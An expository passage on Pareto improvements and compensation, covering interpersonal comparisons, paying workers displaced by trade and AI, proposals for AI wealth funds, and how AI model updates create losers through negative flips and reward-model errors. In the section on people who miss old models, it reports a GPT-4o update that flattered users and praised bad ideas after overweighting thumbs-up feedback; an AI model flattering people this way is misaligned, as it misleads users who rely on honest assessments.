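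| Lowest level | 4 | 5 | 3 | (6, 5), (4, 4), (9, 3) |

All three rank (6, 5) above (4, 4), as the Pareto test does, but they disagree about (9, 3). To choose among them, the user has to decide how much total wellbeing to give up for a more equal division. The user must first decide what counts as wellbeing and how to put different people's wellbeing on one scale.

Moore proposes an index of incomes with an adjustable number that sets how much weight equality gets. At 0 the index is the ordinary average, and at 1 it is the geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of the product of their incomes. As the number grows without limit, only the poorest person's income counts. If two people's incomes could be either (10, 10) or (20, 1), the averages are 10 and 10.5, but the geometric means are 10 and about 4.5, so changing the number from 0 to 1 reverses the ranking. Some economists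 would rather leave such pairs unranked and let policymakers decide, but Moore argues that making the number explicit lets people see how the result depends on it.

Comparisons between people also offer a way around Arrow's theorem. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer information about wellbeing the most promising escape from it. Sen explains that measuring the size of each person's gains doesn't help if they can't be compared with anyone else's. But knowing who is better off than whom is enough, even without knowing by how much. For example, a rule could favour the option whose worst-off person is better off, and settle ties by comparing the next worst-off. This rule ranks every pair consistently and never ranks a dominated option above the one that dominates it. But it also prefers (3.1, 3.1) to (3, 100), and would do so even if person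 2's loss were larger.

### Whether refusing to compare is neutral

A sceptic can object that each of these methods presents an ethical judgement as a measurement. Suppose the move from (1, 4) to (5, 2) happens because person 1 steals two points from person 2 and finds two more in the street. The Suppes-Sen criterion still ranks the result higher, because it ignores what people are entitled to. Generalized Lorenz dominance assumes that taking from the better off to give to the worse off does no harm overall. When analysts apply it to incomes, they also ignore differences in need. Robbins's objection also applies to exchange rates, since no experiment shows that such a rate lies between one half and two.

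The facts support some comparisons between people. Pivato imagines that Zara and her family are safe and healthy while Juan and his family are suffering in a concentration camp. Zara is better off on any view of wellbeing. People also compare their own states of mind at different times, such as when they remember being happier in an old job or decide whether to start therapy. Pivato argues that someone who can compare their past and future selves can probably compare some other people too. Sen cites the philosopher Donald Davidson, who doubted that we could understand much about other people's minds without comparing them with our own.

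Sen adds that we can compare people's resources or opportunities instead of their states of mind. This makes measurement easier, but someone has to decide how much weight to give health relative to income or freedom. The weights make no difference if Zara is ahead of Juan in every respect, but if she is healthier and he is freer, who counts as better off may depend on them.

The sceptic who refuses all comparisons between people is also making a judgement, because refusing them means ruling out no exchange rate, even one at which a Roman's death counts for almost nothing beside Nero's pleasure. The sceptic may reply that leaving two options unranked makes no claim about which is better. That is a good defence of the Pareto ordering, but not of a Pareto-only rule. If the baseline is inaction, the rule forbids stopping Nero from burning Rome, because stopping him would make him worse off.

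An official can make the judgement easier to check by publishing the exchange rate at which the verdict would change. If one person gains 10 units and another loses 7, the gain is larger unless each of the loser's units is worth more than about 1.43 of the winner's. People who disagree about the change can then argue about whether the true rate is likely above 1.43.

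## Paying the people who lose from a new technology

A decision-maker who won't compare one person's gain with another's loss can compensate everyone who loses from a new technology in full. The technology then passes the Pareto test as well as Kaldor's, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers. The government has to find the losers, measure what each has lost, raise the money, pay it out and check that nobody is still worse off. A mistake at any stage can leave some people worse off, and guarding against mistakes makes the plan more expensive.

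### How a gain of 100 can fail to cover a loss of 30

Suppose a weaving machine brings mill owners and cloth buyers a total gain of 100, while 30 hand weavers lose 1 each. If the government knows who the 30 weavers are, it can take 30 from the winners and pay each weaver 1, which still leaves the winners 70 ahead.

Suppose officials can't tell these weavers from 60 others, who lose nothing because they make a kind of cloth the machine can't produce. To reach all 30 losers, officials have to pay 1 to each of the 90 weavers, which leaves the winners only 10 ahead. Raising the money also has a cost, since taxes discourage work and someone has to collect them. If each unit paid out costs the winners 1.25, payments of 90 cost them 112.5, which is more than the 100 they gain, so the plan fails.

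| Who receives 1 each | Cost of raising a unit | Cost to the winners | What the winners keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 losers | 1 | 30 | 70 |
| 30 losers | 1.25 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 30 losers and 60 others | 1 | 90 | 10 |
| 30 losers and 60 others | 1.25 | 112.5 | −12.5 |

Even in the last row, the machine's gain of 100 exceeds the weavers' loss of 30 plus the 22.5 it costs to raise the money. But the 60 weavers who lost nothing receive a total of 60, and the government can't take it back without knowing who they are.

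Unequal losses make the problem worse. If half of the 30 lose 0.5 and the other half lose 1.5, the total loss is still 30, but a flat payment has to be 1.5 to leave nobody worse off. Paying 1.5 to 90 people comes to 135, before any cost of raising the money.

*Pigou Creates Losers* turns this reasoning into a condition that researchers can check with data. The condition relates the size of a policy's gains to how well officials can predict each person's loss from the facts that determine the payments. The paper's main application is a petrol tax to reduce carbon emissions, for which it finds that a Pareto improvement is not feasible. The difficulty is that two families may have the same income and number of children, but one drives 50 miles a day and the other walks to work. A rebate based on income and family size gives both the same amount, so a rebate large enough to compensate the first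 overpays the second.

### Exaggerated losses and holdouts

Officials could ask each weaver how much he has lost, but he has a reason to exaggerate if the payment depends on his answer. Records of past pay are harder to fake. *Wage insurance* uses them when someone loses a job and takes a new one at lower pay, and covers part of the difference between the old pay and the new. It can still change behaviour, since a worker who will recover half of any pay cut has less reason to look for a better-paid job. People may also join a declining trade to qualify. A cut-off date in the past prevents that, but it also excludes people who joined later for other reasons.

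Requiring each loser's consent, as Buchanan wanted, would give better evidence. But a veto also lets each loser demand more than he would lose. Suppose the mill can't install the machine until all 30 weavers agree. Each would accept 1, but he knows that the winners would still have 70 left after paying everyone that amount, and that they need his signature. If every weaver holds out for 4, their demands come to 120 and the machine is never installed, even though everyone would have gained at 3 each.

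If the government offers a fixed payment and the weavers have no veto, they have no reason to hold out. Paying each of the 30 weavers 1.5 comes to 45 before collection costs. But a weaver who lost 2 is still worse off, and officials can't tell his complaint from a bluff. Buying only from volunteers works better when the project doesn't need everyone. A government that wants to retire 100 of 500 fishing boats can buy them from the owners who ask for the least money, and no single owner can block the plan.

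Some losses may have no price. A weaver may have enjoyed his craft, or the standing it gave him among his neighbours, and may refuse any sum for losing it. Under the preference version of the Pareto test, his refusal blocks the introduction of the machine. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, note that jobs can provide meaning as well as wages, and suggest that subsidising jobs may do more good than handing out money. Such subsidies help someone who wants to work, but do less for someone who wants to keep doing the same work and to have other people need it.

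### Taxing goods instead of paying people

The second welfare theorem relies on personal lump-sum transfers, and many economists thought that without them nobody could say whether free trade benefits everyone. Dixit and Norman argue in *The Gains From Free Trade* that this pessimism is groundless, because taxes on what people buy and sell are enough to compensate the losers.

In a simple example, a farmer produces ten loaves and a weaver produces ten lengths of cloth. Each loaf and each length sells for £1, so both people earn £10. Both want equal numbers of loaves and lengths, so each buys five of each. The country then opens to trade, and imported cloth costs 50p a length. The weaver could now earn £5 by continuing to weave or £6 by moving to a farm, where he could produce six loaves.

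1. The government taxes cloth at 50p a length, so that shoppers still pay £1.
2. It subsidises the weaver's pay so that he still earns £10. Both people can now buy exactly what they bought before.
3. Employers face the new prices, at which the weaver is worth more on a farm. He moves there, and his employer pays £6 and the government £4.
4. The tax on ten lengths of cloth raises £5, so the government has £1 left. It can cut the tax to 40p, which makes both people better off.

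| | Farmer buys | Weaver buys |
|---|---|---|
| Before trade | 5 of each | 5 of each |
| Free trade without the taxes | 6.7 of each | 4 of each |
| Free trade with the taxes | 5.3 of each | 5.3 of each |

The government only has to keep the old prices in place for households while letting employers respond to the new ones, so it doesn't have to ask how much either person minds the change.

The scheme makes demanding assumptions. Dixit and Norman assume that the country can't get better prices from foreigners by restricting trade. The government must also know the old prices and be able to tax or subsidise each good and each kind of work separately. Finally, something, such as cloth here, must become cheaper for everybody when the government spends the surplus.

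In *Trade Adjustment Assistance and Pareto Gains From Trade*, Feenstra and Lewis object that people can't always move freely between industries. In the example, the weaver earns £10 whether he weaves or farms. If moving costs him anything, he will keep weaving, and the £1 surplus disappears. Feenstra and Lewis would add a subsidy for moving, with the same amount offered to everyone willing to move. To set it, the government needs to know only how moving costs vary across the population, not each person's cost. If moving costs the weaver 60p, he will move for a subsidy of 70p, which leaves 30p of the surplus to share.

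The farmer and the former weaver now do the same job, but only the former weaver receives £4 from the government. The farmer could raise his income from £10 to £14 by passing as a former weaver, so the government still has to find out who the losers are. New technology is harder to compensate for than imported cloth because a new product has no old price to preserve, and a student who was training to be a weaver has no old wage.

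### When progress in AI could benefit everyone

Korinek and Stiglitz ask under what conditions AI, or any other technology that replaces workers, could make everyone better off. They begin with an imaginary insurance market that opens before people know whether they will be workers or innovators. Everyone would insure themselves against losing from the technology, and when it arrived, the winners would pay the losers under contracts they had signed willingly.

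Nobody can buy insurance against losing income to a new technology. Workers would have had to buy it before anyone had thought of AI, because the premium rises as soon as the risk looks real, and insurers can't easily write a contract about something that nobody has invented. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that redistribution after the technology arrives brings the economy closer to what an ideal market would have produced. This is a good answer to people who oppose compensation as interference with the market, but it doesn't show how much any particular worker should receive.

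Without insurance, new technology can always benefit everyone if redistribution costs nothing and markets work well, but it may not if redistribution is costly, as with the payments that cost 112.5. Workers who would lose then have good reason to oppose the technology. For the same reason, Korinek and Stiglitz call the Luddites rational for opposing machines in the English textile industry.

If markets work badly, even costless redistribution may not be enough to compensate everyone who loses from a new technology. Better farming methods in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries lowered food prices and farmers' incomes. Many farmers couldn't borrow the money to move to a city, and they bought fewer factory goods, so city workers suffered too. Korinek and Stiglitz describe this account as one interpretation of the Great Depression, in which a technical advance left less to share.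 They add that private innovators may pursue inventions with the same effect, as in some high-frequency trading, though they doubt that this applies to most AI.

Korinek and Stiglitz are more hopeful about raising the money. In their long-run model, machines can do all the work that people do, and the gains go to things in fixed supply, such as land. Taxing these things doesn't reduce their supply, so the government can compensate workers without discouraging production. Taxes on very large fortunes may also do little damage. They doubt that Bill Gates would have worked any less if he had known the government would take half of his returns above $10 billion. If they are right, raising a unit from such people costs close to 1 instead of 1.25, and the plan to pay all 90 weavers passes.

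But each innovator contributes only a little to inequality, so each has a reason to leave the payments to others, and many spend money on avoiding taxes instead. Promises to support the losers once innovators are richer are also not very credible. Korinek and Stiglitz analyse broad groups, such as workers and entrepreneurs. They concede that if every individual counts, strict Pareto improvements "will be very difficult to find", since even a successful innovation harms the competitor it replaces. Their conditions therefore show when workers as a group could gain, though some workers could still lose a lot.

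*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models two groups of workers. AI raises the wages of those whose work it complements and lowers the wages of those it can replace, so a Pareto improvement requires payments from the first group to the second. The required tax grows as more firms adopt AI. For example, if the groups are equally large, everyone earns 100 at the start, and AI changes their wages to 140 and 80, each worker in the first group must pay 20 to bring the second group back to 100. If wages later reach 200 and 60, the payment rises to 40.

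| Wages | Tax that restores the second group's 100 | Tax that keeps both groups' incomes equal |
|---|---|---|
| 140 and 80 | 20 (14 percent) | 30 (21 percent) |
| 200 and 60 | 40 (20 percent) | 70 (35 percent) |

Both taxes make the change a Pareto improvement, but a legislature that sets the rate only at the start will later undercompensate the second group.

Governments could also tax the technology itself. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2019) assume that a government can tax income and the firms that new technology affects, but can't make personal transfers, and they prove that technological progress is still always welcome. The reasoning resembles Dixit and Norman's, because a government that taxes the new machines heavily enough can keep wages and prices where they were and collect the extra output as revenue. The proof doesn't show that governments will set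 such taxes.

The taxes that Costinot and Werning recommend are small. MIT's *Should we tax robots?* gives their estimates as 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value and 0.03 to 0.11 percent for trade, given current US income taxes. On a $100,000 robot, the tax would be $1,000 to $3,700, less than a tenth of a $40,000 salary. It is meant to reduce inequality without losing too much output, not to repay the people whom robots replace. Costinot and Werning say the recommended tax may even fall as automation spreads and inequality grows.

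### Compensation for American workers who lost to imports

The United States has run a compensation programme of this kind for decades. Trade Adjustment Assistance pays for retraining and extends unemployment benefits for workers who lose their jobs to imports or to their employer moving production abroad. A group of workers petitions the Department of Labor, and an investigator decides whether trade caused their job losses. Older workers could also claim wage insurance.

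The payments were much smaller than the losses. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local areas with more and less competition from Chinese imports. For each extra $1,000 of imports per worker, annual household earnings fell by about $549 per working-age adult. Government payments of all kinds rose by about $58 per resident, mostly through medical, retirement and disability benefits. Trade Adjustment Assistance accounted for less than a dollar of that increase. These figures are averages for whole areas, so they include people who lost nothing, and a worker whose factory closed could lose far more than $549.

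The programme did help many of the people it reached. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) used the fact that some investigators approve more petitions than others. Cases were assigned to investigators almost at random, so workers with lenient and strict investigators should otherwise have been alike. Hyman estimates that approval raised a worker's total earnings over the next ten years by about $50,000, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. An official evaluation by Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012), *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, found worse results over four years, when many participants were training instead of working. Hyman's method is more convincing because it doesn't depend on finding a comparison group that resembles the participants in every way that matters.

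But Hyman compares workers who received help to those who didn't, so the $50,000 doesn't show that anyone recovered everything they had lost. His method also reveals that two workers with equally good claims could be treated differently because different investigators handled their petitions, which is a serious fault in the programme.

The programme has mostly closed. According to the US Department of Labor, the programme has been unable since 1 July 2022 to certify new workers or serve those who lost their jobs after that date. The department's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025) records that 1,147 petitions covering 192,296 workers were awaiting investigation by March 2025. The department has requested 43 percent less money for the programme in 2027 than Congress provided for 2026. A bill before Congress would restore the programme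 and let even a single worker file a petition. Workers who agreed to freer trade on the understanding that they would get government help cannot withdraw their agreement.

### Buying out taxi licences

People who lose from a new technology are much easier to identify when they hold a licence. The Australian state of Victoria used to limit the number of taxis, so some licences in Melbourne sold for about A$500,000. Ride-hailing apps such as Uber then let passengers book other drivers. In 2017, the state abolished the old licences and opened the market. It paid holders A$100,000 for their first licence and A$50,000 for each of up to three more, and introduced a levy of A$1 a trip to help cover the cost.

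The state didn't have to ask anyone how much they had lost, and no licence holder could delay the reform by refusing to sell. But someone who had bought a single licence for A$500,000 got back a fifth of the price. Someone with five licences received A$250,000 for four of them and nothing for the fifth. Prices had already fallen well below their peak before 2017, so the payments look more generous compared with prices just before the reform than with prices before the apps arrived. Drivers who rented licences no longer had to pay for them, but they faced more competition and received no compensation for it.

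An office worker who loses her job to AI has no licence she could sell. Her loss depends on how long she would have kept the job and what she would have earned, and no official can look up either.

### Proposals to share the gains from AI

Several proposals from 2026 avoid having to find the losers by paying everyone. In April, OpenAI suggested a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in other firms that adopt AI. Gardels quotes the plan at length in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Every citizen would have a stake in the fund, which could pay its returns directly to them. The plan leaves open how to finance the fund, so nobody can yet say who would lose by paying for it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested elsewhere that companies above a certain size hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value each year. For a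 company worth $1 trillion, that would be $25 billion a year, at the expense of its existing shareholders.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as exploratory and invites others to develop them. *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that in August the company awarded grants to 14 independent projects to do so. Under the fund as described, an illustrator who loses her income to AI would receive the same dividend as a surgeon who loses nothing, and she might receive none if she isn't a citizen.

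Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger fund. The biggest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50 percent of their stock (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Fortune (2026) gives the threshold as $200 million in annual sales. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5 percent dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

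That dividend comes to $350 billion. Someone who lost a $50,000 salary and found no other work would still be about $49,000 a year worse off. If AI displaced five million workers, the government could use the same money to pay each of them $70,000, but it would have to identify them. The shareholders would lose half their holdings, so the bill is not a Pareto improvement on the present. Sanders argues that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge and on the creative work of tens of millions of people. If the baseline is what people have a right to, the shareholders' loss doesn't count, but only for people who accept his argument and so see the public as claiming its own property.

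Support for public ownership extends beyond the left. In *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that President Trump is interested in making the public partners in AI companies. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing the use of AI instead of its owners, through a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. If AI companies pass this tax on to customers, a small business that relies on AI could end up paying to compensate someone else.

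Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, would direct more of the money to workers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* matches the response to the level of unemployment:

- At about 5 percent, the government would expand investment accounts that could hold stakes in AI companies, and offer wage insurance, training grants and incentives for firms to keep their staff.
- At about 10 percent, it would expand unemployment insurance and add support for particular industries.
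- At unprecedented levels, it would need new taxes and lasting income support, perhaps a basic income or a public wealth fund.

Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* adds that children, young adults and workers in exposed jobs could draw on their investment accounts when changing careers. An earlier collection of proposals by Anthropic includes letting businesses deduct the cost of training workers as easily as they now deduct that of AI systems.

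Linking support to national unemployment makes sense for a government with a limited budget, but it leaves gaps. A translator who loses her career while national unemployment is 5 percent has lost as much as she would have at 15 percent, but gets less help. Wage insurance pays nothing to someone who can't find another job, or to a graduate who never gets a first one. Incentives to keep staff don't help freelancers.

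In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests financing long-term income support through taxes on relevant companies or a higher tax on capital gains. These taxes would leave investors worse off unless they gained more from AI than they lost to the taxes, as people who own AI stocks might but someone selling a family business might not. Amodei expects growth to be fast enough to make such costs bearable. But he considers people's need for meaning and purpose, which he thinks policy can't address directly, more important than their need for money. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) likewise calls financial support necessary but not sufficient.

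Payments can also come too late. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* notes that when power looms displaced hand weavers in Britain, productivity rose while wages stagnated. A weaver who died before wages recovered was worse off for the rest of his life, however much his grandchildren gained. To check whether this is happening again, a government could track the earnings of people in exposed jobs for ten or twenty years, and pay more where earnings fall behind. Anthropic and Amodei both want better official statistics on displacement, which would be a start. Earnings records would still miss people who kept their income but lost work they valued.

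## Testing changes to a widely used AI system

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. A change that harmed one in a million of them would harm 1,200 people, and a change fails a strict Pareto test if it harms even one. If users' risks were independent, each user's risk would have to be about one in 1.7 billion for the change to have an even chance of harming nobody.

Changing one behavior of a language model without affecting others is also hard. Training adjusts the same large set of numbers that produces every answer, so an update meant to improve a model's arithmetic may also change its advice about grief. A developer can test many thousands of questions before a release, but users will soon ask billions of others.

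### Right answers that turn wrong

A *negative flip* is a task that an old model got right and its replacement gets wrong. For example, when researchers asked which animal is the loudest on Earth, the open model Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) counted negative flips, which are questions the old version of a model answered correctly and the new version got wrong, in five updates of small open models. They gave both versions the same questions from six benchmarks, two each for multiple-choice knowledge, maths and programming. All five updates raised average accuracy, but each produced negative flips on every benchmark.

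| Update | Average gain in accuracy | Old right answers that turned wrong (lowest and highest benchmark) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 4 points | 3% and 42% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 6 points | 8% and 29% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 7 points | 14% and 55% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 9 points | 4% and 45% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | 20 points | 5% and 47% |

The highest figure comes from the harder set of maths problems. The new Mistral model got wrong 248 of the 449 problems its predecessor had solved, but it solved enough others to raise accuracy by 1.8 points.

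Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. On the hardest knowledge test, which has four options per question, the models scored little better than chance, and a lucky guess will be wrong three times out of four when repeated. Losing a lucky guess makes someone worse off *ex post* but not *ex ante*, because the old model was no more reliable on such questions. The models were also small by current standards. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, and a model that made none would have no negative flips.

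Writing tasks have no such ceiling, since one good summary can still be worse than another. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) compared summaries of conversations before and after an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. The average score barely changed, but 49 percent of the summaries scored lower than before. The score measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person, so many of these drops may be too small for a reader to notice. The same study found negative flips on 2 to 12 percent of all questions in multiple-choice and maths tests. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, which counts only questions the old model got right.

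A negative flip takes a right answer away from someone, but it doesn't necessarily leave that person worse off overall. Suppose an update corrects the answers to 6 percent of the questions people ask and breaks the answers to 3 percent, at random. Someone who asks one question has a 3 percent chance of being worse off. Someone who asks 100 has about a 12 percent chance of losing more right answers than they gain, and for someone who asks 1,000 the chance is about 1 in 2,000. But if 1.2 billion people each asked 1,000 questions, about 600,000 would still be worse off.

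In practice, the losses affect some users more than others. A chemist, for example, may mostly ask the kind of question that the new model handles worse. Some errors are also more serious than others, and one wrong answer about a drug dose can matter more than a hundred better recipes.

### People who miss the old model

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. It later explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings. Users in a small trial before the release had seemed to like the update, so a Pareto test based on their preferences might have approved it. The rollback probably disappointed some of them.

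That August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and the company restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was hundreds of thousands of people.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied how people reacted to GPT-5 and to an earlier update of Replika, a companionship app. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors, but adult subscribers outside Italy lost it too. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the researchers analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38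 percent for Replika and from 20 to 33 percent for ChatGPT. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20 percent of those on Replika and 15 percent of those on ChatGPT also mentioned mental health.

People who post on Reddit about a chatbot are probably unusually heavy users, and words like "depressed" in a post are not a diagnosis, so the study can't show how common such grief is. But a strict Pareto test doesn't need a representative sample, because a change fails if even one person ends up worse off. The posts leave some doubt about whether anyone did, since someone who grieves for a month may later be glad to have moved on.

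Keeping the old versions would have hurt people too. Replika's update was a response to a risk to children, and GPT-4o's flattery may have encouraged people in plans that harmed them. The Pareto ordering probably leaves the old and new versions unranked in both cases.

### Seven changes and their likeliest losers

Fixing a bug can harm users who have adapted to it. Suppose a chatbot wrongly adds a blank line at the top of every table, and a small business has written a program that deletes the first line of each table before printing its invoices. After the developer fixes the bug, the program deletes the column headings instead. Software engineers know this problem as *Hyrum's law*, after the engineer Hyrum Wright. Once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each observable thing it does, whatever its makers promised. Echterhoff and colleagues similarly argue that replacing one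 wrong answer with a different wrong answer can hurt people, because they learn to work around the errors a model usually makes.

The developer could reply that it never promised the blank line. That amounts to using what each party had a right to as the baseline, so the business loses nothing by the fix because it had no claim to the bug. If the baseline is the present situation, the fix makes the business worse off and is not a Pareto improvement.

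Making the service cheaper or faster without changing its outputs has a better chance of passing the Pareto test. If the developer runs the same model on faster chips, users get the same answers sooner. The most likely loser is someone outside the service, such as a translator whose customers switch to the chatbot when its price halves, or someone who gets more spam because spam now costs less to write. A user can also lose if the lower price helps her competitors more than it helps her. So this change passes only if the test excludes losses from competition, as it had to in Chapman's example of the lost contract, and losses from what people do with cheaper text.

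Reducing flattery makes users who enjoy it worse off, if we judge by their preferences. Many of them may still gain in wellbeing from honest criticism. But someone who has just lost a job may need encouragement more than an accurate assessment of their business plan, and would then be worse off by both measures.

When a developer reduces refusals, the people made worse off have often never used the system. A nurse who asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous now gets an answer, and so does a man who asks how to track his former girlfriend's phone. The former girlfriend is worse off, so the change is not a Pareto improvement.

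Increasing refusals reverses these results, and the nurse is worse off. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) treats a withheld right answer as a kind of negative flip. Its method lets a model that answers questions about images decline those that have no answer. The method changes nothing else, so users lose a right answer only when the model withholds it. The threshold for declining is set by checking how many right answers the model would withhold on a separate set of images. This can keep the number low but can't guarantee that it is zero.

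Since neither raising nor lowering the refusal rate is a Pareto improvement, a Pareto-only rule would keep the rate at whatever level the developer started with, even if that level was a mistake.

A new default style usually causes smaller losses. If answers become shorter, a student who learned from the long explanations is worse off, although she can ask for more detail if she knows that she can. If a chatbot starts to use more tables, a blind user's screen reader may not work as well with its answers. A strict measure of gain would count both losses, which a coarse one would miss.

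An optional feature is the change most likely to be a Pareto improvement, provided that it stays off until someone turns it on and leaves the system unchanged for everyone else. Even then, what the feature produces can affect other people. A tool that imitates voices may help a man who has lost his own, but it may also help a fraudster deceive somebody's grandmother over the phone. A setting that enlarges the text affects only the person who uses it, so it is about as close to a certain Pareto improvement as a developer can get.

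### Responses that every rater would prefer

It may also be possible to improve some of a model's answers, because a common training method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, can go against preferences that everyone shares. In this method, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns from their choices to score responses. Further training then makes high-scoring responses more likely.

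Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a reward model can score one response higher than another when every rater prefers the other. This can happen even when training has found the best possible fit to the raters' choices. Replacing the higher-scoring response with the one everyone prefers would then benefit every rater.

A small example adapted from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how this can happen. Suppose responses differ only in detail and courtesy, and all raters give courtesy twice as much weight as detail. The reward model has to learn one weight for each feature, and the squares of the two weights must add up to 1.

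| Response | Detail | Courtesy | Raters' score | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

All the raters prefer C to B, but the reward model scores B higher.

1. Training tries to give the preferred response in each pair a clearly higher score, and the penalty shrinks as the gap widens.
2. A is much more detailed than B and C, so a large weight on detail separates A clearly from both.
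3. B and C are nearly the same, so no choice of weights can separate them by much.
4. More weight on courtesy means less on detail. The best overall fit gives detail a weight of almost 1 and courtesy about 0.06, which handles the two large differences well and gets the small one wrong.

The example limits the size of the weights directly. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that disagreement among raters can also limit it. If some raters prefer A to B and others prefer B to A, widening the gap between the two scores fits some of their choices better and others worse, so training keeps the weights moderate.

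A more complex reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can persist when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and in simple neural networks of any fixed width of two or more. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), traces the problem to generalisation. A reward model that could score every response independently would respect unanimous preferences, but it could not score a response that nobody had rated. To score new responses, a reward model has to use the same limited set of weights for all responses.

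These proofs show that the reversals can happen, but not how often. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured them in real data, where each person in a group of five had ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. A standard reward model with fixed features reversed 2.24 percent of the pairs on which all five people agreed. Their own method, which treats each unanimous or majority preference as a requirement and penalises the weights for every requirement they fail to meet, reversed 0.44 percent.

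Ge and colleagues proposed a different remedy, a rule that ranks responses from the top down, starting with those that win the most majority contests, and allows only rankings that respect every unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy would keep the usual training and change the data instead. They prove that this training preserves unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover every kind of difference between responses equally, although the proof assumes conditions that real data can only approximate. In the example, this would mean adding comparisons between responses that differ in courtesy.

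So some changes would please all the raters but might still harm some users. If one user in ten prefers B to C, five raters chosen at random will all prefer C 59 percent of the time. Since large groups of raters seldom agree, Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity matters more when a developer trains a model on a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, and treats each principle as a voter. A response that does better on every principle may still be worse for a user whose needs the principles leave out.

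Correcting one pair can also change the scores of other responses, because all the scores depend on the same weights. Halpern and colleagues caution that a reward model with good properties doesn't guarantee a chatbot with the same properties, since the later training can change how likely each response is in other ways. A developer would therefore have to test the finished model for negative flips as well.

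### Ways to leave fewer people worse off

The simplest protection is to make a new version opt-in. Nobody who likes the old model has to leave it, and people who switch can normally switch back. But many people never change a default, so most of those who would gain from the new version may never try it. Making it opt-in also doesn't protect people who don't use the service. If the new version refuses fewer requests, a man might use it to help him track his former girlfriend's phone, and she has no say in whether he opts in.

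An opt-in release requires the developer to keep the old version running, which takes computers and staff that could serve other users. The old model's knowledge also goes out of date, attackers have more time to find its weaknesses, and people who stay with it miss improvements. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) used language models to judge whether documents were relevant to a search. With one set of instructions, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7 percent of the judgements Llama 3 got right, while moving back lost 21.8 percent of those Llama 3.1 got right. A Pareto test with Llama 3 as its baseline counts only the first loss.

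Keeping an old model available only postpones some of the losses, unless the developer keeps it forever. The people who chose GPT-4o until February 2026 had another six months to grow attached to it. Advance notice and a way to export old conversations might soften the loss, but users would still lose the old companion.

A developer could instead give everyone the new model and send risky requests back to the old one. Sheng and Lu sent back the 10 percent of requests that seemed most likely to produce a negative flip. The table shows the results when they chose these requests by comparing the two models' outputs.

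| Update and task | Negative flips avoided | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, school maths | 27% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, programming | 31% | none |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, programming | 29% | +1.8 points |

Accuracy can fall because the old model also gets requests that the new one would have handled correctly. Only the Gemma update gained clearly, and its 29 percent figure comes from just 5 of 17 flips. No signal worked in every test. The new model's confidence was the better signal in the Qwen test, where it caught 40 percent of the flips, but it caught none in the Gemma test. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing which ones worked, which a developer can't do in advance. The method requires keeping both models running, and some signals require running both on the same request.

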